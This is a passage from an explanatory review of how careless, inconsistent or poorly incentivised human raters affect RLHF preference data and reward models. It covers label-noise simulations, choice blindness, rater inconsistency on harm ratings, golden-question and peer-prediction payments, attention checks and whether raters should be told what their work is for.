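Nobody knows how many votes on Chatbot Arena are random. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) note in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that no one has studied the incentives of the site's ordinary visitors, so they had to assume a figure. When they replaced 10% of about 55,000 votes with random ones, two of the three chatbots they followed moved five places on a leaderboard of 64, one up and one down.

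This result differs from the example in which the order survived random clicks, because that example assumes enough votes for chance to even out. The three chatbots together appeared in less than 10% of the data, and a few unlucky votes can decide the order of close competitors. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes, or about two in a dataset of 55,000, could change which model ranked first. However, the researchers searched for the votes that mattered most, and a random careless vote would rarely be one of them.

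Label noise affects reward models less, since they can learn from many different pairs what good answers have in common. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 80% on a standard benchmark when a quarter of its training labels were randomised, close to its score without the added noise. With all the labels randomised, it scored 53%, little better than guessing.

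The example of choosing by length is probably extreme. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that people were only slightly more likely to choose the longer answer. But even a slight preference for length can matter, because RLHF greatly amplifies it, according to research that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises. Length can also be a good reason to prefer an answer. The same paper cites evidence that two methods of reducing the influence of length made reward models less accurate overall, and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. A developer who assumes that raters choose longer answers only out of laziness would therefore discard some real preferences.

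### Telling carelessness from other causes

An odd-looking label can have several causes, and a single vote is not enough to tell which one applies. Repeating the comparison and asking other people can narrow them down.

| Cause | If the same rater judges the pair again | If attentive raters judge the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random clicking | She often changes her vote | They mostly agree with each other |
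| A shortcut | She repeats her vote | They differ from her when the shortcut fails |
| Unstable preference | She often changes her vote | They may change theirs too |
| Real disagreement | She repeats her vote | They are divided, and each repeats their vote |
| A hard task | She may repeat the same mistake | They make mistakes too |

Agreement alone is a poor test of raters' effort. In the example with a gap of 0.5, two attentive raters would agree about 53% of the time, while two who picked the longer answer would always agree. A developer who kept only the raters with the highest agreement would therefore keep those who did not read the answers.

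Experts disagree even when they have good reason to pay attention. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71% of the time. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life, as one would expect if they disagreed partly over taste. Low effort could have contributed, but it does not easily explain the difference between subjects.

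The task can be hard even for people with years of practice. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare legal work that an AI had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers preferred the version designed to be better about 67% of the time. This is close to the 66% in the example with random clicks, so a developer who looked only at the win rate could mistake careful lawyers for raters who clicked at random on a third of the questions.

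A reward model's disagreement with its own training data is similarly ambiguous. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) audited HH-RLHF, a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic. A reward model trained on the dataset still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable. If the better answer in every pair led by 1 point of reward, people would still choose the other answer 27% of the time, and a perfect reward model would disagree with those choices.

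Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, label the pairs. It agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had matched that choice both before and after training on HH-RLHF. It agreed in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with the human choice both times. Two separately trained models therefore disagreed with many of the same human labels. The raters could have labelled those pairs carelessly, or both models could favour responses of a kind that the raters did not.

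### Raters who did not notice a swapped choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when their choice is misrepresented. Fifty participants from Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After half of these choices, Wu showed them a single answer, presented as the one they had picked, and asked them to explain why. Four times, it was secretly the answer they had rejected. Participants detected only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and found a similar rate in 2005 when they swapped photographs of faces.

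The computer recorded each choice before the swap, so the result is less alarming for preference data than it sounds. A rater who can't remember which answer she picked may still have picked the better one. The result also doesn't show that her preference was unstable, because nobody asked her to repeat the comparison.

The written explanations suggest several reasons why participants did not object to the swaps. In 34.5% of the trials, the explanation matched the participant's original choice, so they remembered something about it. In 21%, it matched the swapped answer. In 35.5%, it was vague enough to suit either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". Vague praise may be a sign of low effort, but a person who saw little difference between the answers would also have little to say. Some participants may have been reluctant to complain, since nine described the swaps in a final questionnaire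 after objecting to none of them at the time.

Asking people to repeat a comparison tests stability more directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were more consistent when they had first called an answer "much better" (74%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59%), though with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

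A rate of 68% sounds low, but the Bradley–Terry model allows for it. If a person picks her favourite with probability p each time, her two votes will match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. Someone who reliably leans towards one answer, choosing it four times out of five, would therefore look this inconsistent. Such votes are still useful for training, provided that her lapses do not all favour the same kind of answer.

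### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Wu then simulated the effect of wrong labels by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of the HH-RLHF training pairs. He trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

The mean reward margin is the average score of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected ones. It halved in the smaller model when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and in the larger model when 32.6% were. A random click is wrong only about half the time, so raters would have to be very inattentive to halve the margin by clicking at random. They would have to do so on roughly 33% of comparisons for the smaller model and 65% for the larger one.

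Swapping some of the labels hardly changed accuracy, the standard check, which is the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It reached chance level only when half of the labels were wrong, which left no information in the data. Wu found statistical tests that could detect even the 10% level, but they require several trained models or a clean model for comparison, and a developer with careless raters would not have the clean labels needed to train a clean model.

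Swapping 30% of the labels changed the order of answers as well as shrinking the gaps between them. If all the gaps had shrunk in proportion, the order would have stayed the same, and the developer could have compensated by weakening the penalty λ. Instead, the smaller model's ranking reversed on about 20% of pairs, compared with the same model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, roughly 12% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. Ordinary variation between training runs could account for some of these reversals.

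Random errors also made the model rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were swapped. Perhaps noise obscures subtle qualities more than obvious ones like length. If so, raters who click at random could produce some of the same bias as raters who pick the longer answer.

To test whether this would affect the answers users receive, Wu had another model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the answer it scored highest. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. The more labels were wrong, the less it helped to choose from a larger set of answers, and with half of them wrong it did not help at all. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising anyway, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady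 improvement. However, the reward model used as the judge was itself trained on imperfect labels, and Wu did not train a language model on the corrupted scores.

The harm depended as much on which labels were wrong as on how many. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins erased nearly all of what the reward models had learned, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. This is worrying because raters probably make more of their errors on difficult pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement. But Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, and a rater who guessed on hard pairs would get about half right. The test therefore exaggerates the harm from guessing, and better represents raters whose shortcut usually leads to the wrong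 answer.

HH-RLHF already contained errors before Wu added more. He estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were wrong, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates 39%. The estimates differ partly because nobody knows the right answer for most pairs, and different methods count different things as noise. Because Wu created the extra errors himself, his simulation shows how wrong labels affect a model but can't show why raters produce them.

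### Inconsistent ratings of harm

A person can give conflicting ratings because she is not trying or because she has no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have no settled view, and that developers treat their answers as preferences when they have none. One rater in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

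Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone changed their rating of an identical reply by at least 15 points. They read the cases and attributed 25 to the lack of any real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, 4 to confusion or careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled view. These are judgements about what people were thinking, and the largest category is the least certain. A rater with no opinion about a greeting might give it 10 one day and 100 the next, but so might a rater who moved the slider anywhere just to reach the next question.

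Their figures on harm come from another dataset. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency = (variance of her ratings within the theme) / (variance expected if the theme's prompts were a random selection).

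A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all the prompts. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower for harm than the other half, so removing them would make the average judgement stricter. Removing people who clicked at random around the same average as the other raters would not change it much.

Filtering out inconsistent raters appears to have changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for about 11% of prompts in Ghafouri and colleagues' study, rather than the 18.6% they report. In their appendix, they repeatedly drew five raters from the full group, its consistent half or its inconsistent half, and compared the majority verdicts. Using only the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% seems to combine the two counts, although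 only the first measures the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters.

Even 11% is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that people disagree about, so many averages were probably close to the dividing line of 50, where a small change can flip the verdict. Dropping a random half of the raters would also flip the verdict on some prompts, and the share that flipped would be a useful benchmark.

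The measure may also count a rater's distinctions between prompts as inconsistency. Prompts about the same theme are not equally harmful, so a rater who gives 20 to a question about preventing self-harm and 90 to one that encourages it will have a high variance within the theme. A stricter colleague who gives both 95 will look more consistent. Part of the 13-point difference could therefore be real disagreement about how much harm is tolerable. In that case, filtering would give stricter people more influence over the AI instead of removing noise.

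Comparing prompts with the same meaning avoids this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three such pairs in PluriHarms and found that 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The wording may have changed her opinion, she may not have understood the technical terms, or she may have stopped reading. Three pairs are too few to generalise the exact percentage to other prompts.

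Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inattention cannot be the whole explanation, because people who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently were still inconsistent elsewhere. This rules out raters who never pay attention, but not those who disengage strategically, saving their effort for the questions they think someone will check. The researchers also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

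### When reporting an error means more work

The clearest evidence that raters save effort comes from an experiment that varied how much work an honest answer required. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 people on Prolific to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables and marked the suggested figure for each as correct or incorrect. A randomly chosen half also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

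People who had to supply the right figure reported fewer errors and missed more real errors. This looks like strategic disengagement, since saying "correct" let them move on, but they also raised fewer false alarms. Of their judgements, 68% were right, compared with 66% in the other group, and Beck and colleagues found no difference in accuracy after adjusting for participants' characteristics.

The fall in false alarms suggests another explanation for part of the result. Someone who has to find the right figure must look at the table again, and may discover that the AI's figure was right. The extra work could therefore have made some people more careful and others less willing to object.

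Much of the inaccuracy was unrelated to effort. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those where the AI had used a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke the task's rules about what to count, which were harder to understand. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, though the bonus was only £0.75 and most could expect not to win it.

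The kind of error can also change while overall accuracy stays similar. When a reviewer misses an AI's mistake, it stays in the data, and an AI tends to repeat its mistakes. A new model trained on the reviewed labels could learn such a repeated mistake, as a reward model learns a shortcut. False alarms may be more scattered. Participants with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, so a workforce that trusts AI could pass on more of the AI's mistakes.

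### From avoidance to a worse AI

None of these studies recorded whether raters had turned down information about their work, so the idea that avoidance damages preference data is an inference that depends on several steps.

1. **Raters skip information that they could easily get.** Participants in laboratory games and in experiments on AI training often do this, but nobody has measured it among paid raters.
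2. **The information would have changed their votes.** Learning about AI training made some people reject more unfair offers. A conscientious rater who declines to see her accuracy report might vote the same way with or without it.
3. **The missing information affects many votes in the same direction.** If skipping the guidance only makes votes more random, the examples above suggest that the reward model will usually keep the right order. If everyone who skips it keeps rewarding the same mistake, the order can flip.
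4. **Quality checks do not catch the problem.** Raters who have skipped the same page can agree with each other perfectly. Those who share an employer may also make similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200 could provide only as much independent evidence as 48, if answers within each group had a correlation of 0.1.
5. **The reward model learns the error, and training passes it on.** Wu's simulation supports the first half of this step. For the second half, there is the formula for how training magnifies a small lead, and Wu's finding that corrupted models choose worse answers.

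Suppose a page of guidance explains why one kind of medical answer is unsafe, and raters who read it choose the safer answer 65% of the time, compared with 50% for those who skip it. If half of the raters skip the page, and it would have influenced them as much as it did the others, the safer answer wins 57.5% of comparisons instead of 65%. Its fitted lead over the other answer falls from 0.62 to 0.30. If such questions make up only 2% of the data, the reward model's overall accuracy would barely change.

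Only part of that loss would come from a wish not to know. In the classic laboratory game, image concerns explained a little under a quarter of the avoidance. If the same share applied here, raters protecting their image would account for less than 2 of the 7.5 percentage points. The remedy might depend on the raters' reasons, although the damage to the AI would be the same.

Poor work could also lead raters to avoid their accuracy reports, since a rater who has been rushing has more reason to dread hers. If a developer found that raters who left their reports unopened gave worse labels, it would still not know whether opening the reports would have improved the labels.

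## Trials of ways to keep feedback providers informed and attentive

To find out whether reports or guidance improve raters' work, researchers have to decide who gets them. A few teams have run such experiments, changing what raters know, how they learn the task or what they earn. The experiments are small, and two of the main ones used a grid game and simulated cars instead of chatbot answers. Information and instructions changed raters' votes in most of the experiments, but whether this is an improvement depends on what the developer wants the votes to measure.

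### Teaching raters to judge as the algorithm assumes

Every method of learning from comparisons assumes something about how people make them. Developers usually adjust that assumption to match people's behaviour, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to behave as the method assumes. Their participants first learned a set of point values, then compared short paths taken by a vehicle on a grid. Moving one square usually lost 1 point, a coin earned 1, reaching the destination earned 50, and hitting a sheep lost 50.

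On one assumption, people prefer the path with the higher score. On another, they prefer the path with less regret, meaning the points it gives up compared with the best possible play. Each puts a different gap into the function σ from the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score_A − score_B), or σ(regret_B − regret_A).

Suppose path A goes three squares away from the destination and picks up a coin, while path B goes three squares straight towards it. A scores −2 and B scores −3, so the first formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. But A leaves the vehicle six squares further from the destination than B, so A is 5 points worse overall, even with the coin. The second formula predicts that people will choose A less than 1% of the time.

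The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one formula or the other, and tested the second in a new game as well.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Votes moved towards the score formula | Votes moved towards the regret formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's score or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to work out score or regret | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
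| Gave the same teaching, then a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | No clear change |

The first design, which showed raters the true values, only shows that influence is possible, because a developer who had those values would not need raters. The last design changed the wording of the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making. Rewording a question is easy, but its effect is hard to control. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to promote a third formula significantly moved raters' choices towards the regret formula instead.

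The p-values overstate the strength of the results. The tests compared individual votes, but each person cast about 50, so a few unusual people could have a large effect on the results. The researchers also removed people who failed comprehension and attention checks. In the teaching experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the untaught group but 1 of 11 from the group that learned about regret. The lessons may have made people more attentive, or the difference may be due to chance.

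Votes that fit the formula better did not always produce a better AI. Teaching people to judge by score made their votes more predictable, but the rewards learned from those votes led to worse driving than rewards learned from the votes of people who had not been taught.

A more basic objection is that such training replaces the rater's own view with the developer's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people turn their values into votes. This is convincing for the grid game, where the researchers supplied the values, but less so for chatbot answers, where nobody can observe a rater's values separately from her votes. If a lesson leads her to favour blunt answers over kind ones, she may be expressing her values more accurately or adopting someone else's.

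Whether training should replace a rater's own view depends on why the developer asked for it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, providing independent evidence, and exercising authority on behalf of the public. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT had the first role. The company wrote that it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences, and it generally screened out applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. It makes sense to train such raters to think like the designers, but doing the same with a representative sample of the public would defeat the purpose of consulting them. Coyne warns that a company could then pass off its own choices as other people's.

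### Telling raters what the AI can do

A rater's vote can also depend on how competent she thinks the AI is. Suppose one car takes a short road along a cliff and another takes a long road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but an AI that learns to take it and steers imperfectly may go over the edge. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such beliefs affect votes. They randomly assigned people on Prolific to watch a video of a simulated car driving well, one of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each pair showing a faster drive and a more cautious one.

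People who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the good-driving group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. Written comments suggested that the videos had changed beliefs about the car, as intended.

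The result depends on a heavily filtered sample. The researchers recruited 259 people, kept 146 after quality checks, and analysed only answers given with extreme confidence. Another explanation for the effect is that watching a crash makes people cautious about driving in general. Showing some participants a crash by an unrelated car would test this.

Accurate beliefs about an AI should in principle help raters train it, and in one simulation they mostly did. Dandekar and colleagues trained an AI on votes from simulated raters in a grid with a cliff, varying how often the AI moved at random and how often the raters assumed it did. In three of four cases, the AI did best when the raters assumed the correct rate. In the fourth, where the AI moved at random 10% of the time, raters who wrongly assumed it never did so produced an average return of 3.1, against 1.5 for raters who were right.

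The researchers recommend telling raters about an AI's known limits or showing them its latest behaviour from time to time. The videos also illustrate the risk that a single unrepresentative clip could mislead raters as easily as inform them.

### Paying for careful answers

Information does little for a rater who earns more by ignoring it. One remedy is to hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones and pay a bonus for getting them right. Suppose a rater earns $1 for nine comparisons, plus 50 cents if she correctly answers two hidden questions. Clicking at random, she gets both right 25% of the time. If careful work gives her a 95% chance on each, she gets both right 90% of the time. Care pays when

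bonus × (chance of passing with care − chance of passing by guessing) > cost of care.

If a careful rater has a 90% chance of earning a 50-cent bonus and a guesser has a 25% chance, care raises the expected bonus by 0.50 × (0.90 − 0.25), or about 33 cents. For a rater whose time is worth $12 an hour, one extra minute of care costs 20 cents and is worth it, but three extra minutes cost 60 cents and are not. Doubling the bonus would raise the gain to 65 cents, enough to justify the three minutes. Using more hidden questions would also help. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, a guesser passes only 5% of the time and a careful rater 99%, so care is worth 47 cents at the original bonus.

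Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tried a scheme like this with 90 people on Prolific, who chose the safer of two chatbot answers. The bonus was half the base pay. For 45 people, the two hidden questions were ordinary comparisons for which a reward model predicted the answer with near certainty. The other 45 saw the same comparisons with an explicit instruction added, such as to select the second answer.

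Among people given the ordinary-looking questions, those who got both right were 92.2% accurate on the other seven comparisons, and those who missed at least one were 81.1% accurate. With explicit instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary-looking questions are better at identifying careful raters. With so few people, though, the difference between the two accuracy gaps (11 and 7 points) could easily be chance. One of the explicit instructions also told people to select the more harmful answer, so someone concentrating on the main task could fail it.

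The experiment shows that hidden questions can help to find careful raters, but not that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it. Beck and colleagues compared people with and without a bonus on a task that involved checking emissions figures, and found no meaningful difference.

Hidden test questions have other weaknesses. They need clear answers, so a rater who can spot the easy questions could concentrate on those and guess on the contested ones, where human judgement matters most. If a reward model chooses the questions, the answers marked correct could reflect any shortcut it learned from earlier raters. A rater who secretly uses a chatbot to do the work would probably pass the test.

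Raters may also respond to better monitoring by doing just enough to pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this mathematically in *How Humans Help LLMs*. They calculate how far a company's gain under each payment scheme falls short of what it would gain if it could see effort directly. When pay rises steadily with measured quality, checking four times as many answers cuts this shortfall to about a quarter. With an all-or-nothing bonus, the shortfall falls only to a little under half. They also propose judging raters by their self-consistency, which requires no official answer, but a rater who always picks the longer response would also score well.

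### Why paying for agreement can punish honesty

When a question has no correct answer, a developer could instead pay raters for agreeing with each other. In the simplest scheme, called output agreement, a rater earns a bonus if she gives the same answer as another rater. Suppose the bonus is 10 cents, and she knows that 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B.

- If she votes for A, she expects 7 cents.
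- If she votes for B, she expects 3 cents.
- If she tosses a coin, she expects 5 cents.

A rater who carefully reads both answers and prefers B therefore earns less than one who reads neither. She does best by voting for A, so the developer never learns that she disagreed. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) gives the condition for honesty to pay, which is that a rater's own opinion must be the one she thinks another rater is most likely to share. Raters who know they hold a minority opinion do not meet this condition. Raters could also all agree to choose the first answer and collect the full bonus every time.

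Economists have designed payments that are harder to exploit. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) describes one that uses three raters' reports, with a bonus for agreement and a penalty that cancels it if everyone gives the same report regardless of the question. There is still little evidence from paid raters about whether such schemes work. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026), for example, tests a payment for similar rankings on artificial data and on an existing dataset of people's sushi preferences, which were collected without that payment. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) adds that rewarding effort may disadvantage people who have less time or are less familiar with the task.

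Removing raters who disagree has a similar effect to paying raters to agree. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that developers often reach high agreement scores this way, which silences minorities on questions such as what counts as toxic. Coyne's distinction suggests that agreement is a reasonable test when raters check something like a medicine's dosage, because persistent disagreement there is a sign of error. But raters who report what their community finds offensive need not agree, and a developer who pays them to do so will get a false picture of the community.

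### Attention checks

Raters have less to do in an attention check, where they only have to show that they are reading. Developers of preference datasets already use these checks widely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset for which 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase were attention tests. Groups of 500 raters could start the main work only after collectively passing at least 85% of these tests. During the main work, raters had to explain 28% of their choices in writing.

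Passing one attention check is weak evidence that a person is paying attention elsewhere. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) re-examines a survey with four checks and finds that people who passed one were only modestly more likely to pass another. Checks can also miss careless raters who give the same answer every time. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), the right response to the check images was "Not at all harmful", so a rater who called everything harmless would have passed. The researchers therefore flagged raters who gave that response unusually often, and reviewed timings and written comments by hand before discarding anyone's data.

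Raters who use AI are a newer problem. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which people labelled posts about well-being, banned AI help, blocked known browser agents and excluded labels from anyone who had selected and copied the text. All three projects used checks to screen data but did not test whether checks make people more careful.

### Getting raters to open the information

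The best-supported ways to get people to look at information come from outside rating work. Requiring participants to choose whether to look greatly reduced avoidance in some money games, and a rating platform could easily add the same requirement. Shortening disclosures seems less promising, because people in the AI-training experiments spent about as long on brief ones as on detailed ones.

In her article for SPSP, Vu suggests making the ethical option the default and putting less moral pressure on people, so that looking at the information threatens their self-image less. For raters, this could mean showing the guidance automatically, under a title such as "How the assistant answers medical questions" instead of "How your choices affect patients". Vu notes that reducing moral pressure needs more systematic testing. Chan's loan experiment offers some indirect support for it, since people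 with money at stake avoided an explanation less when the screen described it as purely financial.

### Whether to tell raters what their judgements are for

Consent is one reason to inform raters, even if their labels stay the same. A worker who would refuse to help an army or a surveillance company cannot do so if nobody tells her who the client is. Ignorance may also make the labels worse. Coyne points out that raters who receive vague instructions have to guess whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own opinion, so the data mix answers to different questions. Secrecy also does not give the developer uninfluenced opinions, because raters already receive instructions on what counts as good behaviour, as D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) note in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*.

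There is little evidence that knowing the purpose makes people more careful. In a dictator game experiment in Frankfurt, telling the dictators that their choices would affect a future pair made no detectable difference to how selfishly they chose.

One argument for withholding the purpose from raters is that disclosing it changes the question. Raters are asked for a reaction when the question is "Is this answer offensive?" and for a rule when it is "Should the AI be able to say this?" Coyne considers the first question compatible with any of the three roles and the second an invitation to exercise authority. A developer who wants to predict what users will find helpful needs reactions. Treiman and colleagues found that people who know they are training an AI make different choices, even after the training stops. Telling raters afterwards would respect them more than never telling them, but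 it could affect their work on the next project.

This argument justifies less secrecy than many raters now face. It supports delaying details that would influence a particular judgement, but not hiding the client's name or the fact that an AI will learn from the work. Most paid raters already know they are training an AI. A developer could ask them to consent to the general purpose, including the kinds of client involved, and to receiving some details later.

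A third option is for the developer to randomly choose which consenting raters see a fuller explanation, and to store with each vote the exact wording that the rater saw. Comparing the two groups would show how much the fuller explanation changes votes. The developer could then train separate reward models on the two sets of votes, in line with Coyne's advice to collect different kinds of judgement separately. If an explanation later proved misleading, the developer would know which votes it had affected.

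Records of who opened a page can also harm raters, because a supervisor could use them to penalise those who didn't. But comparing the randomly assigned groups requires only each rater's group and a total count of readers, so the developer doesn't need to log individual behaviour. Outsiders would benefit only if developers published the records with the votes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data.
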